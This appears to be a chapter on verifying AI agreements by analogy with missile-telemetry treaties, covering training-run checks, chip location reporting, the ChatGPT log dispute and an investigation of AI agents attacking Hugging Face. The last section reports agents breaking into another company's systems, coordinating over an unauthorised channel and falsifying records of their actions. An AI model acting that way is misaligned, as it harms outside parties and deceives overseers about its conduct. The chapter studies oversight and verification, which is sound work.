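If neither government trusts the chips in the other's data centre, they could analyse the records somewhere else. Shavit proposed "trusted clusters" for this, and Baker and colleagues worked out how two rivals might share one. The inspecting side would supply and secure the computers. The inspected side would control the room around them, search people as they left, block radio signals and limit how much information came out. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would jointly build, maintain and secure.

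The computers there could repeat parts of the training run. Suppose the developer in the example had saved a checkpoint every hour, which makes 2,160 one-hour segments. The inspectors pick a segment at random, load the checkpoint from its start, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. A facility with 1,000 chips of the same type would need about 20 hours to repeat one hour's work by 20,000 chips, so it could repeat 30 segments in 25 days. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the segments, the inspectors would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one of them.

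This check is stronger than New START's telemetry exchange because the inspectors choose the sample. But it can verify only the work the developer declared. If the developer began with a model already trained elsewhere, every segment might match even though the declared total left out the earlier training. Inspectors would have to confirm that the first checkpoint contained only random starting values. Researchers have also shown that a developer may be able to fake checkpoints, and tests to detect the fakes are unfinished.

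To repeat the work exactly, inspectors at the facility would want the same type of chip as the developer, but that chip might contain a hidden flaw that its makers knew about. The inspectors could instead convert the developer's code to run on chips they trust, but the results would match less exactly. One expert told Baker and his colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

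By mid-2025 nobody had built such a facility for this purpose, and Baker and colleagues listed building even small clusters that both sides could secure as an open problem. A facility that a rival had helped to design would hold a complete copy of a developer's checkpoints, data and code, so a leak would be worse than the loss of any telemetry tape. States accepted some of this risk in nuclear inspections when they let foreign inspectors work near centrifuges and missiles, but those inspectors could not copy a missile and carry it away, as someone could with a checkpoint.

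### Committing to records before inspection

A developer could use cryptographic commitments to keep most records on its own premises until inspectors need them. A commitment is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, and changing the file would change the string. During the training run, the developer would send the inspectors a commitment for every checkpoint, data file and version of its code. If the inspectors later picked a segment of the run, the developer would provide the files for that segment inside the neutral facility, and the inspectors would check that they matched the commitments.

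A cryptographic commitment to training records would protect them from later alteration, much as START I's open broadcasts protected telemetry tapes, but without revealing their contents. Under New START, commitments to telemetry would also have let the parties select flights at random for data exchange without open broadcasts.

The commitment is weaker than a broadcast in one important way, because it proves that a file has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the file was genuine at the time or that the developer committed to everything. Proving those things requires an independent source. Harack and colleagues suggest chips with confidential computing, which would produce the commitments themselves, or special network equipment that would commit to all traffic passing through it. The parties would inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Harack and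 colleagues consider the components of the network version mature but say that its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. They estimate that developers could produce some equipment of this kind in as little as several months, whereas new chip features would take years to spread.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that its training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations without showing anyone the model or its data. But producing the proof takes many times more computation than the run itself, which rules it out for a run of this size. The proof would also share the commitment's weakness, since it would not show whether the developer had carried out other runs.

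Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computations in data centres, but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues were more cautious about the technical layers of verification, which they thought a determined state could probably evade until research had advanced substantially. Funding was small for the task. One philanthropic fund gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on verification devices attached to chips, and funders expected to add $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025.

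### What researchers take from missile telemetry

Telemetry is a minor topic in this literature. Baker lists START I's ban on concealing flight-test data as a measure against deception, alongside random sampling and checks on inspectors' equipment, because the ban made it harder to submit fabricated data. For AI, this implies that a declaration is weak evidence without a separate measurement to compare it with, and most of the proposals above aim to provide one.

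He draws a more sceptical lesson from New START. Citing Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, he describes the treaty's telemetry exchange as a concession to senators who wanted it because telemetry had been so central to START I. A government negotiating an AI agreement might face similar pressure to demand training records that the agreement's rules did not require, especially if its own intelligence agencies had come to value them.

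Baker bases his main argument on inspections, such as New START's counts of covered re-entry vehicles. He concludes that verifying AI training would become no harder than the verification problems governments have already managed, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips and governments begin with a limited system that they can expand. Other researchers also look beyond telemetry. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, and the online essay *If you can't trust then verify* draws on the work of American inspectors who X-rayed containers leaving a Russian missile factory.

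Baker is optimistic partly because the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. He sets aside the accusations made under earlier treaties, arguing that they were ambiguous and that verification played a limited part in them. That is reasonable for measuring how often verification catches cheating. But those disputes are the closest precedent for a cap on AI training, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit and then could not agree on what evidence the testing side had to provide. START I's inspections worked after negotiators had settled that question.

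Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that the comparison holds. They argue that treaty verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards. Their example is a neutron detector developed for the INF Treaty to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. They say AI has no equivalent test to reveal a harmful system before it does harm, and that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to convince all experts.

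Their objection is strong against an agreement that bans dangerous systems and much weaker against one that limits training operations. Chips and electricity can be measured, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out, while software can't be weighed or counted. But an easily measured limit may not be the one that matters. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a cap of 10²⁶ would allow more powerful systems each year. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a post on an online forum, also doubts that checking totals such as the number of training operations would be enough.

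A more effective rule would probably require more revealing evidence. If an agreement banned certain kinds of training data or required tests for dangerous abilities, inspectors would need access to the data or the model, which would no longer be surplus information. The Americans' 1977 definition of a new missile type would likewise have made guidance data necessary for verification. Baker and colleagues see an advantage in using the same equipment to check many rules, since each check begins by establishing which model, data and code a developer used. A government that wanted to accept only a cap on operations might refuse the equipment for that reason.

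## Chip location reports, chat logs and incident logs in AI disputes of 2025 and 2026

No treaty yet obliges an AI developer to hand over training records, so governments have not had to argue over them. But in 2025 and 2026, regulators, judges and outside researchers asked technology companies about other records, namely chip location reports, transcripts of chatbot conversations, and logs of AI agents that had broken into another company. Each time, the people asking wanted a fairly narrow fact, and the record contained much more.

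### Chips that report where they are

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there through other countries. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that export-controlled chips have some means of verifying their location. Sellers would have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone astray. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who backed a similar bill, also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In July the White House's AI policy plan recommended exploring location checks.

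An export official needs to know only whether a chip is somewhere its licence allows. A trusted computer near the declared site sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a private key stored inside it and sends back. The computer checks the signature and times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 15 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If a chip licensed for Malaysia answers a computer in Singapore that quickly, it cannot be in mainland China.

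A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, unless he has extracted the chip's private key and installed it on a machine in Singapore. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the customer is honest. A slow reply proves little because the network may be congested. Silence is also ambiguous because some legitimate customers keep their chips off the internet for security. An official would have to ask for more data to resolve these cases.

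The same connection could carry much more than a location check needs:

| Signal | Use in checking location | What else it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply | Identifies the chip | Which chips a customer owns |
| Reply time | Limits the chip's distance | Roughly where a data centre is |
| Utilisation and memory traffic | None | How much computing the customer does, and when |
| Power and temperature | None | Busy periods, cooling faults |
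| Software versions and errors | None | Weaknesses that an attacker could use |

Foster's other idea requires the chip to carry out commands sent from outside. That makes it a means of control rather than evidence, but a foreign buyer cannot easily tell whether a chip that responds to queries would also carry out commands.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that designed most of the chips in question, to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and to submit documents. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained either feature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors allowing remote control. Its chief security officer,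 David Reber, wrote a few days later that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers.

American politicians had given Beijing a reason to ask, but a proposal for future chips is not evidence of what is inside existing ones. Nvidia also had no easy way to prove its denial. Buyers could monitor an H20's network traffic to see whether it sent reports, but that would not show how it would respond to a command it had never received. A fuller answer would require a sample of chips to take apart and the chip's design files, which are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets. Settling China's question about whether a hidden function existed therefore needed far more evidence than settling the American one about location.

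In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets customers monitor their own chips. It collects readings such as power use, utilisation, memory bandwidth, temperature and errors, and sends them to a service that Nvidia hosts. According to Reuters, it could also estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel to and from Nvidia's servers, at first only for Blackwell chips. Nvidia said that the software could not control the chips and that it planned to publish the code of the part that runs on customers' machines. Publishing that code would let customers see what the program sends, which comes close to what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, although they would still have to trust the chip itself.

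The software has the same weakness as New START's telemetry exchange, because the party under suspicion decides whether to take part, and a smuggler will not install it. It also collects nearly everything in the table, although the export question needs only the first two rows. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had already secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of servers. These devices collect almost no unneeded data, since they show only where a crate goes, but they stop being useful once somebody unpacks the crate and finds them.

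No one negotiated terms for chip location reports. By the end of 2025, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act but had not passed it, and Nvidia had written its own location software, which was voluntary. Beijing had separately demanded proof from Nvidia about suspected back doors, but the Chinese regulator had published no proof that one existed.

### ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times case

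The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT could recite its articles word for word. Other news publishers brought similar claims. In May 2024 the publishers asked for the logs of conversations related to their content, to find out how often, if at all, ChatGPT recites their articles to ordinary users.

The plaintiffs at first worried that OpenAI was deleting evidence. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig.*, ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI therefore had to store conversations that people thought they had erased. The duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

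The parties next disputed what OpenAI should hand over. OpenAI (2025) set out its side in an objection filed on 24 November. The company compresses old conversations for storage and cannot search their content until it unpacks them, so the parties agreed to work from a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI then unpacked them and removed information that identified the users.

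In October the publishers asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI replied that it would search the sample and hand over only the conversations about the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99 percent of the sample was irrelevant, based on the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to match their request.

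The sample had to be large because relevant conversations were rare. In a sample of one million, the publishers could expect only 10 to 60, too few to measure the rate well. With 200 to 1,200, the error from chance falls to roughly 3 to 7 percent. But in principle, the publishers could count these conversations without reading the rest of the sample, if they had the matching conversations, the size of the sample and some assurance that the search had not missed any.

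That assurance was hard to give because ChatGPT can reproduce a paragraph from a newspaper without naming the newspaper, so a search for "New York Times" would miss it. Spot checks would not help much. If the search had wrongly rejected one in every 100,000 of the conversations it excluded, publishers who read 10,000 of them would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding a miss. A program that compared every conversation with the publishers' archives and released only close matches would have worked better, though it too would miss loose paraphrases.

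The publishers objected to search terms for a different reason. They said that negotiating the terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. American officials in the 1980s had refused to name the telemetry channels they needed for a similar reason. OpenAI called the publishers' fear unsubstantiated, since parties to lawsuits routinely exchange search terms and had done so in this case. OpenAI had the better argument on this point, because a list of search terms would have revealed little beyond what the complaint already said, whereas a list of channels could have exposed the limits of a listening post.

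The publishers could also claim an interest in conversations that did not contain their articles. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang found the logs relevant to OpenAI's allegation that the Times had manipulated its evidence, which is easier to judge with knowledge of how people normally use the chatbot. OpenAI might also use its figure of 99.99 percent to argue that hardly anyone uses ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper, and the publishers would want to test that claim. These questions were broader than the one in the publishers' original request, so less of the material was surplus.

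On 10 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She faulted the company for not explaining why removing identities from the logs would not protect users' privacy enough, given that the case's protective order also limits who may see the logs and how they may use them. She also cited a case in which a court had required Anthropic to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so that court had not had to weigh users' privacy.

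OpenAI argued that removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, because the content can identify the speaker. It cited the search queries of 650,000 users that the internet company AOL published without names in 2006, from which two Times reporters identified one user. OpenAI also relied on a federal appeals court's ruling that a protective order could not justify giving investigators thousands of irrelevant wiretapped calls. In a case more like this one, a judge had ordered the parties to search a weight-loss company's chat logs first because they contained so much personal material.

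The AOL example shows that the risk is real, but the risk was smaller here. AOL put its data on the internet, where anyone could try to identify the users, while a court order bound the publishers' lawyers and experts. START I had also protected telemetry tapes by restricting who could see them. Such a rule limits the damage from surplus information but not the amount handed over, so it protects users only as long as everyone with access obeys it and keeps the files secure. The number of people with access was also likely to grow, because, as OpenAI noted, other plaintiffs in the consolidated litigation had asked to inspect all 20 million conversations as well.

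On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. The protections he pointed to were the cut to 20 million logs, the removal of identities and the protective order. He reviewed her ruling for clear error, so he did not decide whether a search would have been better.

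This dispute ended because a court set the terms. The Standing Consultative Commission had no judge, and a Soviet commissioner could refuse an American request he disliked. But the millions of people whose conversations were at stake took no part in the court case, and a company with its own reasons to limit disclosure was the main defender of their privacy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much data. His criticism is fair for the conversations OpenAI chose to keep, but not for those Wang ordered it to keep.

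### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the conditions under which they worked.

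On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded several subjects, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

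The investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices. The company then invited them back twice, and the evidence grew each time. The transcripts record the agents' actions and their "chain of thought", the text a model writes to itself while working. The message board was an unauthorised channel the agents had set up to communicate.

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
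|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and part of the message board; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million board entries | Too little time and too much doubt about completeness for confident findings |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and the full board | Main types of message and how agents reasoned about ethical limits, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
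| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | How many agents joined the attack, the order of events, and that some agents had falsified records |

OpenAI picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and could trace a quarter of them. The final set came from a much simpler search for any transcript that mentioned the board. With that set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely author for six more.

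Finding one untraced message in 100 is good evidence that agents outside the set wrote few of the messages. If they had written 5 percent, a random draw of 100 would include at most one of theirs only about 4 percent of the time. The method resembles START I's comparison of a tape with an intercepted broadcast, because it uses one record to test another. But both records came from OpenAI, whereas the Americans made their own recordings of Soviet flights. The test could reveal a missing transcript if its messages were still on the board, but not an episode missing from both records.

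Several of the main findings depended on the fuller set of transcripts. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, figures they could not have reached from 285 transcripts. They found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though the cases they identified were small tests. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

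Answering these questions therefore required nearly all of the record, whereas a few hundred conversations might have been enough in the ChatGPT case. An investigator trying to establish whether agents conspired does not know in advance which messages matter, and if the company under investigation chooses which messages to hand over, it can leave out important ones without intending to mislead.

The additional data was hard to review because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credits. They checked its work where they could and found serious errors. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the AI's analysis had been "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning.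 The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI did not let the investigators question the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out experiments on what the model would do under other conditions. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for data, though they did interview nine researchers in some depth.

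The published report leaves out some of what the investigators saw. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and its usual reason was intellectual property. It removed details of how the main model was trained and used, how large the agents' budgets were and how often their computing environments reset. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model only as an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol".

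Passages of reasoning might help a competitor understand how OpenAI trains its models, so the company had a plausible reason to restrict them. Readers cannot judge whether 30 was the right number. The investigators state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This assurance is somewhat credible because the three had access to over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said it had not redacted, though they read only selected parts themselves. It would be more credible from someone with no stake in future access. The investigators took no payment other than the credits, but they acknowledged that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgment calls.

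Some readers cared more about the exclusions than the redactions. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September and complained that the auditors could not query the main model. He also charged that OpenAI had known of the agents' behaviour and let the tests continue. The auditors could not confirm or refute this because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. Hawley would need staff messages and security alerts from the weeks before the attack to settle the question, and these are separate records from the agents' transcripts.

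According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thought investigators should also find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. Such an inquiry would need training records, which are more sensitive than transcripts of one test.

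After the incident, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted in October that the arrangement was voluntary and that Anthropic acknowledged it had not settled standards for access, reporting or funding. Anthropic had chosen Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first evaluator. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should evaluate that developer.

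OpenAI announced its own terms in November 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess OpenAI's internal models under separate arrangements. Apollo would work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI could withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection" and would choose which staff Apollo could interview. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine is a critic with an interest in the matter, since its parent, the Center for Investigative Reporting, is one of the publishers suing OpenAI over copyright. The terms it quotes are still very broad. START I also let a tester keep some data private, but it listed the permitted cases, capped the number of flights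 and gave the other side a way to check that the tester had stayed within those limits. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, the company decides when one of its three grounds applies.
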